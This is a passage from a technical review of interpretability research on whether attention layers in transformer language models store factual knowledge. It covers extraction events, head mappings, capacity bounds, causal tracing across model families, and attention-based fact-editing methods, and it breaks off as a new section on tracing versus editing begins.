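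LLaMA-3-8B, a newer model, shows the same transfer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the size of what attention carries from the subject to the last token and finds large values in the middle layers, both for correct answers and for false answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject. A large transfer therefore shows that the model is using the subject, not that it is retrieving a true fact.

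### Which layers write the answer at "of"

Either the attention or the feed-forward layers at the last token could introduce the answer. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each layer and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. They call a match an extraction event. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

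| Outputs at the last token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention, all non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Attention, only the last subject token and the last token open | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Feed-forward, nothing blocked | 31.3 | 41.0 |

Attention is about twice as likely as the feed-forward layers to write the answer at the end of the prompt. The rows overlap because both can write the answer for the same prompt.

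The heads do more than move a finished answer from "le" to "of". The right attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector, whereas in the attention output of an extraction event it ranks first by definition. The heads must either select it from many candidates or add something of their own. When Geva and colleagues fed the late attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before most of the enrichment, the extraction rate fell by up to half, so extraction depends heavily on what the feed-forward layers have written.

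### A subject-to-attribute mapping inside a head

To find out what a head adds when it attends to a given token, one can apply $W_OW_V$ to the token's raw embedding and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives a table of scores,

$$G = W_U\, W_O W_V\, E$$

where the columns of E are the token embeddings. The column for "iPod" lists how much the head would promote every other token if it attended to a bare "iPod". This is the value-output mapping.

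For a small example, take four tokens, "iPod", "Walkman", "Apple" and "Sony", whose embeddings e have length one and are at right angles, and let the unembedding use the same vectors. One possible head has

$$W_O W_V = 2\, e_{\text{Apple}}\, e_{\text{iPod}}^{\top} + 2\, e_{\text{Sony}}\, e_{\text{Walkman}}^{\top}$$

Given $e_{\text{iPod}}$, this head returns $2\,e_{\text{Apple}}$. With an attention weight of 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the logit of "Apple". The input contained nothing about Apple, so the link between product and maker is stored only in this head's weights.

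Another head could have

$$W_O W_V = 2\, e_{\text{Apple}}\, e_{\text{Apple}}^{\top} + 2\, e_{\text{Sony}}\, e_{\text{Sony}}^{\top}$$

This head copies company names and ignores everything else, so it returns zero for the bare $e_{\text{iPod}}$. But if a feed-forward layer has already enriched the vector to $e_{\text{iPod}} + e_{\text{Apple}}$, the copying head and the storing head both return $2\,e_{\text{Apple}}$. Knockout and extraction counts therefore can't distinguish them. Their mappings differ in the column for "iPod", where the storing head has a 2 for "Apple" and the copying head has a zero.

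Geva and colleagues looked for such entries in real heads. For each extraction event, they checked whether the right attribute was among a head's ten highest-scoring tokens for any token of the subject's name. They found such a head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their strongest entries included hundreds of pairs, such as Korea and Seoul, Helsinki and Finnish, and Blackhawks and Chicago. This is the best evidence that attention weights in these models contain facts, because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on the output of earlier layers.

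So many matches are unlikely to be due to chance. If the check covers the 25 heads of the layer where the event occurs, a three-token subject gives 750 top-ten entries, equal to 1.5% of the vocabulary. Real lists tend to contain related words, so the true chance rate would be higher, but probably not as high as 30%.

Some of the matches are facts about the subject, but others come from associations with parts of a name. In one published example, a head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact about the iPod. In another, a head in layer 44 maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which counts as a match for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, but the head would promote Amsterdam for anyone with "van" in their name. A third head links "Sven" to Swedish and "von" to German. Such associations often give the right answer, but they mean the 30.2% is not a count of individual facts stored in attention.

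The figure could also be too low. "Space Needle" ends in the token "le", which is a piece of many other words, so a head would not be expected to map the bare embedding of "le" to Seattle. A head might still respond to the vector at "le" once the model has combined the whole name, but the table G cannot show this. Geva and colleagues describe the mapping as an approximation, since real heads receive enriched vectors rather than embeddings.

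Most extraction events therefore fit either reading. To separate the two, an experimenter could remove the attribute from the enriched vector, leave the rest of the subject's representation intact, and test whether the head still writes the answer. In the small example, removing $e_{\text{Apple}}$ from the enriched vector would stop the copying head from writing the answer, but not the storing head. The swap to early-layer vectors comes closest to this test, but it also removes everything else the layers in between added, including whatever they did to combine the name's tokens. Nobody seems to have published a test that removes only the attribute.

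ROME gives some indirect evidence for copying. After a successful edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model's unchanged late heads bring "Paris" to the end of a prompt about the landmark, although no one trained them on that pair. These heads must therefore be able to pass on a city they receive. They could still store "Seattle" as well, if the edit vector is strong enough to outweigh it.

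### Heads whose contributions add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used direct logit attribution, split by attended position, to sort the heads of Pythia-2.8b. They worked with a small hand-written set of facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predicted tokens. For each relation, they compared how much of each head's contribution to the right answer came from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens.

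- Subject heads get more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation.
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation.
- Mixed heads fall between these limits, and attend to both.

In a made-up example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", both connected with the Colosseum. Relation heads add 1.5 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain", both countries. The totals are 3.5 for "Italy", 2 for "Rome" and 1.5 for "Spain", so the model answers correctly even though no single head favours "Italy" over every other answer. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif. They found that the feed-forward layers at the last token also contribute to it by promoting many answers of the right type.

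Subject heads extract attributes of the subject even when those attributes are irrelevant to the prompt. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country of origin, some of them still write "basketball". A head in layer 22 extracts basketball but no other sport, while one in layer 17 extracts a range of facts about countries, including currencies and cities. This modifies the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, in which the last token uses the relation to query the subject for one attribute. In Pythia, much of the selection happens by addition, after heads have already written irrelevant attributes.

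Relation heads, by contrast, promote much the same list of cities for every prompt about a capital, whichever country it names. Replacing the activity of the strongest relation heads with activity from other prompts didn't lower performance on average, so these heads don't depend on the subject even indirectly. Preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

The results from Chughtai and colleagues show that attention carries out much of recall, but they give little evidence that attention heads store facts. A relation head has to get its list of countries from its own weights or from what other layers wrote at the relation tokens, and in neither case does it link the Colosseum to Italy. Subject heads do supply such a link, but Chughtai and colleagues describe them as reading attributes out of a vector that the feed-forward layers have enriched. They also cite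 work by Hernandez and others showing that a linear map can decode such facts from the subject's vector. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also studies recall at the level of heads, using each head's contribution from the last token of the subject as a feature for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors.

### How much an attention layer can hold

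Theoretical results on whether attention can store facts, and how many, depend on which other parts of the model are trainable.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) includes a construction in which attention stores no facts. For N subjects and R relations, each subject's embedding is a stack of R blocks, and each block contains the answer for one relation. The model has one head per relation, and the value matrix of head j has an identity block that copies block j and discards the others. The model answers every question correctly, but its heads contain no information about any subject. All the facts are in the embeddings, whose length must be $6R\log N + 1$. This construction is a larger version of the copying head in the small example, and it proves that heads can specialise in extracting different relations without storing the facts themselves.

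Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, rule out this solution by giving every token a random embedding that training cannot change, so the facts must be in the weights of the attention or feed-forward layer. Their basic way of storing facts is the sum of outer products that Kowshik and Feucht describe, $W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^{\top}$, where $e_x$ is the vector of an input and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector of the matching answer.

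If the d-dimensional vectors are at right angles, such a matrix holds only d pairs. Random vectors allow many more, because the model only has to give the right answer the highest score, without reproducing its vector exactly. The right answer scores about 1. Every other stored pair adds noise of about 1/d, the product of two dot products between random unit vectors, each about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Over N pairs the noise grows to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, this is 0.1, so the right answer still scores clearly highest. The noise becomes a problem only when N approaches $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors, along with a similar result for a two-layer feed-forward network.

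They then apply the device to a one-layer transformer that reads a subject token and a relation token hidden among noise tokens and must output the answer. Let S be the number of subjects, R the number of relations and D the largest number of possible answers to any one relation. An attention layer without any feed-forward layer can answer every question if, up to constants and logarithms,

$$H d_h \ge S + R \qquad \text{and} \qquad d \ge \max(R, D)$$

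where H is the number of heads, $d_h$ the dimension of each head and d the width of the stream. Alternatively, a feed-forward layer of width m can store the facts if md is at least SR, the number of facts, together with a few milder conditions. Attention still needs $Hd_h \ge S + R$ in that case, to pick the subject and relation out of the noise.

A layer of either kind can hold roughly as many facts as it has parameters, but for attention, d must also be at least as large as the number of possible answers to any one relation. Suppose there are 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, which makes 10,000 facts. If no relation has more than 10 possible answers, the attention layer needs $Hd_h \cdot d$ of about 1,010 · 10 = 10,100, or about one number per fact in each of its matrices. If every relation has 1,000 possible answers, d must be at least 1,000, and the product rises to about a million, a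 hundred times the number of facts. The feed-forward layer still needs only md ≥ 10,000. The proof guarantees that these sizes are enough, though a trained layer might need fewer parameters. Real relations such as "located in" have many possible answers, so the guarantee for attention requires more parameters per fact there.

The theory permits both kinds of storage and does not predict which one training will produce in a large model. The one-layer transformer also lacks a counterpart to the enrichment at "le" in GPT-2 XL, because its feed-forward layer operates at the last token, after attention has combined subject and relation. However, the study's analysis of training suggests a parallel with Pythia. A simplified attention model goes through a stage in which it predicts answers from the relation alone, much as Pythia's relation heads do.

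In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) measures capacity by rank instead of parameter count. He arranges a database as a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, with a one wherever a subject, a relation and an object form a true fact. The rank of the table is the smallest number of tables, each the product of three vectors, that add up to it. The rank is low when the facts follow patterns, such as people living where they were born.

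In one of his examples, a single head stores where three people were born and where they live. The head always divides its attention equally between the person and the relation. The entries below are its value-output scores.

| Attended token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born in", the average of the two rows is 2 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, so the head outputs Malaysia. For "Astrid born in", the averages are 0 and 1, so it outputs Singapore, and for "Astrid lives in" they are 1 and 0, so it outputs Malaysia. All six answers are right. But no entry in the matrix records where Astrid was born, since her row is empty and the output depends only on the relation. This is another example of the additive motif, and it shows why a head's weights can contain a fact without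 an editor being able to identify where it is stored.

The example also stops working if we add Dora, who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Astrid's answers require "born in" to favour Singapore more than "lives in" does, and Dora's require the reverse, so no choice of scores gives all the right answers while the head divides its attention equally. The layer needs more heads, or heads that attend differently for different questions.

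Wong proves an upper limit on the rank of the table that one attention layer can produce:

$$\text{rank} \le d + H \cdot d_v \cdot |Q|$$

where $d_v$ is the dimension of each head's values and |Q| is the number of relations. A layer cannot reproduce a table exactly if the table's rank exceeds this limit. As a practical estimate of what a trained layer can reproduce, Wong drops |Q| and uses $d + H d_v$. He compares this with the number of different answers per relation, added up over all relations, which is never less than the table's rank. (One can also add up the different answers per subject and take whichever sum is smaller.) With the dimensions of one GPT-2 XL layer, the estimate is 1,600 + 25 · 64 = 3,200, enough for 32 relations with 100 possible answers each.

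The number of subjects doesn't appear in that last figure because Wong's value-output matrix includes the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the embedding matrix has a row for every subject. Part of what the estimate counts as attention capacity could therefore be storage in the embeddings, as in the construction with stacked answers. Nichani and colleagues' result is the stronger argument that attention weights themselves can hold facts, because it uses fixed embeddings.

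The formula leaves out the query and key dimensions because they only determine where a head attends. To test this, Wong trained small attention layers, up to six dimensions wide with up to four heads, on random databases of at most 200 facts, in 3,947 combinations. Increasing the value dimension improved memorisation more than increasing the query and key dimension did. The estimate was conservative, as layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank bound of 80 when the right answer only had to score highest. When the right answer had to reach a probability of 95%, layers could memorise databases of one to two times their own rank.

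### Early attention in newer models

In some models, attention has a strong effect much earlier, at the last subject token, as well as in late heads at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues saw signs of this in their traces of GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX, and gave two possible explanations. Attention parameters might store more of the facts in these models. Alternatively, because these models have fewer layers, they might have to gather the pieces of the subject's name in one or two layers, which would concentrate the effect of attention there even if it stored no facts.

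Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They ran the noise version of causal tracing on each model's attention and feed-forward outputs, layer by layer, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward layers had the larger effect at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5 models, early attention also had a large effect, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

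DeepSeek made the DeepSeek models in the study by training smaller Qwen and LLaMA models to imitate its larger R1 model. The ones built on Qwen broadly behave like Qwen, and the one built on LLaMA behaves like LLaMA, so the pattern comes from the base model and largely survives further training.

Depth doesn't explain why some models rely on early attention and others don't. Qwen2.5-14B relies on it despite having 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL, whereas the 12-layer GPT-2 Small shows no clear attention effect at the last subject token. Choe and colleagues also compared feed-forward width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separates the two groups.

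They next applied the severing test to the layers with the most concentrated effects. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

The two models with a strong early attention effect lose almost nothing when the experimenters sever the early attention layers. Choe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the method, because information can take other routes around a severed layer. That is possible, but there would be no other route if the model stored the fact only in those layers. The small losses are easier to explain if early attention supplies information, such as the subject's identity, that the residual stream can also get elsewhere. The feed-forward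 layers remain essential in all four models.

Because of this conflict, they also tried a blunter intervention, setting all attention or all feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero for five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the count fell sharply when they removed early feed-forward outputs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, removing early attention outputs also had a large effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in this test, although its trace had shown no clear attention effect. Results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen were inconsistent.

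This test has weaknesses too. Five layers are 10% of GPT-2 XL but 31% of LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the intervention isn't equally severe across models. The test also measures whether the output is about the subject, not whether the model recalls the particular fact. If a model's attention can't combine "Space", "Need" and "le", the model will produce few words about the Space Needle, wherever it stores the facts about it.

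Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They traced 1,000 prompts, again with noise, and measured both the probability of the right answer and its logit minus that of a common wrong answer. Feed-forward layers had their strongest effect in the middle of the network, at the last subject token. The effect of attention peaked in roughly layers 1 to 5 and then fell quickly. They concluded that attention stores facts alongside the feed-forward layers, and based an editing method on this.

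The traces show that early attention matters in Qwen2.5, but they are weak evidence that it stores facts. Liu and colleagues saw the attention effect at the subject's middle tokens as well as its last one, as one would expect if attention were combining the parts of a name. Both studies also corrupt the subject with noise, and Zhang and Nanda's results for GPT-2 XL show that the choice of corruption can substantially change a trace.

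Choe and colleagues tested the name-assembly explanation using one-token subjects, which need no assembly. They rewrote CounterFact prompts to get 100 sentences with such subjects and repeated the restoration trace on four models. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still showed their main effect in early feed-forward layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek relative still showed a stronger early attention effect than the GPT models, so assembling a split name can't fully explain what early attention does in Qwen. In all four models, the token right after the subject became more important than before.

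A strong attention effect at a one-token subject doesn't show that attention stores the fact, because the effect would appear in the trace even if the head added no knowledge. A head at that token can attend to the token itself, and must do so if the subject opens the prompt. Its output is then $W_OW_V x$, a transformed copy of the subject's vector $x$. The corrupted run adds noise to that vector. Restoring the clean attention output gives later layers a clean signal identifying the subject, which the feed-forward layers can use to look up the answer.

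Combining the two interventions would settle this. With one-token subjects, an experimenter would restore the early attention outputs at the subject while holding all later feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Much of the right answer's probability should return if attention had written the attribute itself, but little should return if it had only identified the subject, because the outputs of the layers that look up the attribute would stay corrupted. Choe and colleagues ran the one-token trace and the severing test separately, and no one appears to have published the combination.

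## Can a fact be written into attention weights?

Editing is another way to test whether attention stores facts. If a head's matrices link the Space Needle to Seattle, changing the right entries should make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks. Several groups have edited attention weights, but none of the experiments below changed a fact through attention alone as cleanly as ROME does through a feed-forward layer.

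### Fine-tuning the attention matrices

The first comparison, which predates ROME, is in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the paper that introduced MEND. It tested editing attention matrices instead of feed-forward ones, and in large models the feed-forward edits were consistently more effective.

When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned attention layer 33 of GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they left $W_O$ unchanged and clamped every other weight to within 0.001 of its original value after each gradient step. They kept the limit tight because a looser one could have raised the efficacy and paraphrase scores just by making the model answer "Rome" for other subjects too.

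The model with edited attention weights failed on prompts other than its training sentence. It even continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "the Eiffel Tower", while the model edited with ROME continued with St. Peter's Basilica.

The failure has several possible causes besides the absence of a stored fact. Fine-tuning on one sentence only has to make "Rome" likely at the end of that sentence, and it can do so by changing how the heads respond to "is located in", without changing any entry that links the tower to its city. Heads in other layers could also have kept writing "Paris", since layer 33 contains only 25 of the model's 1,200 heads and Geva and colleagues found subject-to-attribute mappings spread over many layers.

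Attention also did worse in the MEMIT paper's test, which is fairer because Meng and colleagues applied the same editor to attention and MLP layers. But MEMIT takes its keys at the last subject token, while the attention heads Geva and colleagues studied extract attributes at the last token of the prompt. If the attention version kept MEMIT's choice of token, we can conclude little about those heads from the result.

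### The output projection as a second lookup table

Liu and colleagues took their traces of Qwen2.5-7B as a reason to edit both kinds of layer at once. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, treats the output projection $W_O$ of an attention layer the way ROME treats $W_{proj}$. Each head computes a weighted sum of attention values, and the sums from all H heads, placed end to end, form the vector that enters $W_O$:

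$$k = \Big[\sum_j A^{1}_{ij} v^{\text{att},1}_j\,;\; \dots\,;\; \sum_j A^{H}_{ij} v^{\text{att},H}_j\Big], \qquad v = W_O\,k$$

Here k is the memory key and v is the memory value, so the memory key in this method consists of attention values. Liu and colleagues then compute the change to $W_O$ with the same least-squares formula that MEMIT uses for $W_{proj}$.

The edit changes $W_O$ but not $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, so the heads in the first edited layer attend to the same tokens as before. The layer now adds a different vector to the residual stream for a particular mixture of values. In effect, $W_O$ becomes another lookup table that acts on each position separately, much like a feed-forward layer.

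*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) had already treated $W_O$ as a key-value store, although Liu and colleagues present their work as the first extension of key-value editing to attention. The earlier edits were meant to correct answers to two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands?" The memory key comes from the last token of that question, and the memory value from the last token of the simpler question "Who is the mayor of Seattle?" One such edit improved answers to many related questions, so it probably changed how the model combines facts, not just one fact.

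IntAttn-Edit divides the work between the two kinds of layer with a balance factor b. Liu and colleagues calculate it from the logit differences in their traces, by adding up the effects of all layers of each kind:

$$b = \frac{\sum_{\text{attention}} \text{effect}}{\sum_{\text{attention}} \text{effect} + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} \text{effect}}$$

The method multiplies the attention update by b and the feed-forward update by 1 − b. In Qwen2.5-7B, b is 0.3 and the edits go into attention layers 2 to 4 and feed-forward layers 4 to 8. In Mistral-7B, b is 0.1 and the edits go into attention layers 3 to 6 and the same feed-forward layers. Weighting the updates this way assumes that every effect in a trace reflects storage, even when a layer only helps to identify the subject.

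The table shows results for batches of 500 edits. An edit counts as successful only if o* is the model's top answer, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual scoring. Portability is accuracy on related questions that test whether the edit carries over, and locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same.

| Model and dataset | Editor | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
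|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 91.06 | 54.74 | 32.53 |
| | IntAttn-Edit | 92.10 | 56.32 | 34.44 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | MEMIT | 83.58 | 54.22 | 32.76 |
| | IntAttn-Edit | 86.15 | 55.42 | 34.40 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | MEMIT | 72.16 | 43.12 | 32.75 |
| | IntAttn-Edit | 77.81 | 45.96 | 35.93 |

IntAttn-Edit's gains over MEMIT are consistent but mostly small, and the results have no margins of error. AlphaEdit was much further behind on Mistral, scoring 38.71 on the counterfact data. But it beat IntAttn-Edit on Qwen with 300 zsRE edits, by 94.98 to 93.96, although Liu and colleagues write that their method has the best edit success on zsRE at every batch size. Both editors in the table have poor locality, changing about two thirds of the unrelated answers.

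It isn't clear that the attention edit produces the gains. Mistral gained more than Qwen on zsRE, although only a tenth of its update weight goes to attention, compared with three tenths for Qwen. (Qwen also had less room to improve.) The balance factor also shrinks the feed-forward update, and a smaller update may cause less interference when hundreds of edits are made to the same matrices. Running MEMIT with its update shrunk by the same factor and no attention edit would help separate these two explanations. Liu and colleagues tested attention only and feed-forward only at full strength, but those tests can't separate them.

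They also varied b. Edit success and portability were best at moderate values and fell when attention received more weight, while locality and fluency improved slightly. Attention was evidently the worse place for most of the change. Even the part of the attention edit that helps may not work by storing the new object there. Most of the edited attention layers come before the edited feed-forward layers, so changing what attention writes at "le" changes the memory keys of the layers that follow, which may make the subject easier for them to recognise.

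### MEMAT and its corrections to sixteen heads

In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) kept MEMIT's feed-forward edit and then added a correction to a few attention heads. They worked with Åguila-7B, a model for Catalan and English, and translated CounterFact into Catalan, which left 11,229 usable records in both languages.

They first tested how well MEMIT's edits carry over from one language to the other. The edits carried over less well when the subject's name split into different tokens in the two languages, as London and its Catalan name Londres might. The lookup-table picture predicts this, since different tokens give a different memory key. But even for names with identical tokens, the new object led the old one by a smaller margin in the second language.

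MEMAT then adds its corrections in three steps:

1. Insert the facts with MEMIT.
2. For every head, train a small classifier on the head's output at the last token of a statement, to predict whether the statement ends with the old object or the new one. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
3. Add a vector ω to the output of each of these heads and optimise all 16 vectors together, on all the edited facts, to make the new objects more probable. Penalties keep the vectors short and preserve the model's predictions for prompts such as "Space Needle is a".

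The best classifiers were correct about 80% of the time, whichever language the facts and the test statements were in. The result shows that a head's output contains information about whether a statement matches the edited model's facts, but not that the head stores those facts.

With its correction, a head computes

$$\text{head}_i = W_O\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v^{\text{att}}_j + \omega\Big)$$

The vector ω is the same for every prompt and subject, so it can't by itself move the Space Needle to Paris and another landmark to Rome. Any distinction between subjects has to come from the rest of the model. If each head has 64 dimensions, the corrections total 1,024 numbers for 1,000 edited facts.

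Tamayo and colleagues confirmed by experiment that the corrections don't contain the facts. They optimised corrections for one set of facts, went back to the original model, inserted a different set with MEMIT and added the old corrections. The table compares these recycled corrections with fresh ones, both after 1,000 edits in Catalan. The paraphrase margin is the probability of the new object minus that of the old one, in percentage points.

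| Editor | Paraphrase score, English / Catalan | Paraphrase margin, English / Catalan | Neighbourhood score, English / Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 84.0 / 88.3 | 22.2 / 40.4 | 71.8 / 70.5 |
| MEMAT, corrections from Catalan | 86.2 / 89.6 | 27.8 / 47.9 | 72.7 / 71.8 |
| MEMAT, corrections from English | 87.0 / 89.8 | 32.2 / 50.3 | 73.4 / 72.4 |
| MEMAT, recycled corrections from Catalan | 85.7 / 90.1 | 31.6 / 51.1 | 73.7 / 72.7 |

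Reused corrections worked about as well as new ones, and better on some measures. Corrections optimised only in Catalan also helped in English. The success scores rose by at most three points, and the margins improved more clearly.

The corrections also favour the true object when a fact should stay the same, so they don't simply favour new objects. For neighbouring subjects, whose facts shouldn't change, the true object's margin over the false one in English was 7.6 points in the unedited model, 6.6 after MEMIT and 9.9 with recycled corrections. Tamayo and colleagues conclude that their method improves the model's use of knowledge it already has, and the results support this. They are a good reason to adjust attention after an edit, but MEMAT isn't an example of writing a fact into attention.

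### Installing a rule in one channel

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, edited much smaller parts of the network, single attention channels, in a model he trained with the design of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads per layer, width 768). A channel is one coordinate of a head's value vector. One row of $W_V$ determines what it reads at each position, and one column of $W_O$ determines what it writes. The feed-forward counterpart is a single unit, with one row of $W_{fc}$ and one column of $W_{proj}$.

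Strengthening an existing channel usually moves the tokens it promotes as predicted. When Oskin multiplied a channel's activity at positions where it was active, this happened in 88 to 91% of trials, compared with 93 to 94% for feed-forward units. The effect was about a quarter as large as a unit's at the same strength. The predictions were no better than chance unless he accounted for the sign of the value a channel gathers, because a negative value pushes down the tokens the channel would otherwise promote. These edits only amplify what a channel already does, so they don't test whether anything new can be written into attention.

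Oskin tested that by installing the rule "after A, say B", where A and B are frequent tokens drawn at random, without any training. He used the layer's measured average input when A is the current token for the reading side of the edit, and B's direction in the unembedding matrix for the writing side. He wrote each rule into the channel or unit that was least active on ordinary text, and tried seven token pairs at every layer and at seven strengths.

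An edit counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- B reached the top ten predictions where A occurred.
- B did not become more likely elsewhere.
- The model's average prediction error on ordinary text (its loss) rose by less than 10%.

Only 10% of the channel edits succeeded, compared with 32% of the unit edits. Both figures include edits made at strengths that were too weak or too strong, so neither is the success rate at the best setting. The table shows each kind of edit at the lowest strength that brought B to first place.

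| Where the rule goes | Strength | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward unit | 1 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 0.25% |
| Attention channel | 8 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 | 10.3% |

At the strength a channel needs, the loss rises to about the limit Oskin allowed, which helps explain why so few channel edits counted as successes.

Attention dilutes an edit aimed at one token because it averages over positions. Suppose a channel has the value 1 at token A and 0 at every other token, and at A's position the head gives A a weight of 0.2 and spreads the rest over earlier tokens. The channel then delivers 0.2, so the edit must be five times as strong to have its full effect. This also multiplies whatever else the channel gathers, at every position in the text. A feed-forward unit reads only the current position, so it receives the full 1.

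Oskin's measurements fit this explanation. An installed channel averaged 0.38 where A was the current token and −0.06 where A was absent. This difference is about a third of the difference a unit produces. The small negative value, multiplied by 8, may also explain why B became less likely elsewhere.

Some heads dilute the signal less than others because they attend mostly to their own position. In a separate set of trials, Oskin compared the least active channel in a layer with a channel in the head that concentrated the signal most. Using the second channel raised the signal from 0.30 to 1.53 and moved the target from rank 574 to rank 14. But the share of edits that worked and stayed local rose only from 1% to 8%.

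The rule "after A, say B" lacks the relation that a fact has alongside its subject and object, and Oskin didn't test it on paraphrases or neighbouring subjects. The test also favours feed-forward units because the token that triggers the rule is at the current position. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the name ends six tokens before "of", and a feed-forward unit at "of" can respond to the name only after attention has moved the information there.

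For rules that depend on an earlier token, Oskin also edited the query and key side so that the head attends to the trigger's position. This can largely correct the dilution. If ten positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.1, and adding 3 to one position's score raises its weight to about 0.69. Because score scales differ between heads by orders of magnitude, Oskin set the size of the increase relative to the usual spread of the head's scores. Within a certain range, the added bias combined with the head's existing bias toward nearby tokens, and the head attended to recent occurrences of the trigger.

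He then built a two-part circuit. The head attends to an earlier token C and writes a mark into the residual stream, and a feed-forward unit in a higher layer responds to the mark by promoting a target token. In tests with 24 combinations of tokens, the target had a median rank of 29 where C had occurred earlier and 4,970 elsewhere. Some setting brought the target into the top ten for 96% of the combinations, and for 54% some setting did so within the limit on loss. This is the most successful use of attention in the study, but the head only marks that C has occurred, and the link from C to the target is in the feed-forward unit.

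### An edit can work where nothing was stored

Oskin's feed-forward results show why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage. The spare units had almost no activity before the edit, so they can hardly have stored anything about A and B, yet the new rule could be written into them with almost no increase in loss. He also installed such rules with a rank-one update like ROME's, which changes the whole layer. Bringing the target into the top ten raised the loss by 0.0681 with that update, even in the version with the smaller increase, and by only 0.0016 with a single spare unit.

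The same caution applies to IntAttn-Edit. Even if the attention part of the update helps, $W_O$ may just have had room for a new association. A successful edit also doesn't have to remove the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) presents evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact, which the feed-forward layers continue to encode. A change in what attention delivers doesn't indicate that the fact is stored there either. According to *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), mid-to-late attention layers carry most of the shift towards o* even after feed-forward edits.

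Failed edits are also hard to interpret, because an edit to attention can fail when other heads hold copies of the fact, when the editor changed the wrong heads, or when averaging diluted the change. In the experiments so far, feed-forward layers look easier to write facts into, but this doesn't establish where a model stores the facts it learned in training.

A better test would start with a head whose weights already seem to contain the fact, such as the one that maps "iPod" to "Apple". An experimenter could change only that entry, so that the head promotes "Sony" for "iPod". If the head stores the fact, "Apple" should become less likely however the question is worded, and the answers for other products should stay the same. The experimenter would also have to edit any other heads with the same entry, since they could make up for the loss. Nobody chose heads this way in the editing experiments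 described here. Meng and colleagues picked a layer from a trace, Tamayo and colleagues picked heads that distinguish old objects from new ones, and Oskin mostly picked channels that were doing very little.

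## Does finding where a fact is recalled tell an editor where to change it?

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers where causal tracing finds strong effects. The reasoning is that to make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", an editor should change the weights that hold "Seattle". Many researchers also take a successful edit as confirmation that they located the fact correctly. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results matched in GPT-2 XL when averaged over many facts. If tracing guides editing, the match should also hold for single facts. An edit at layer 18 should work better on a fact that traces to layer 18 than on one that traces to layer 5.

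Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction, and it failed.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

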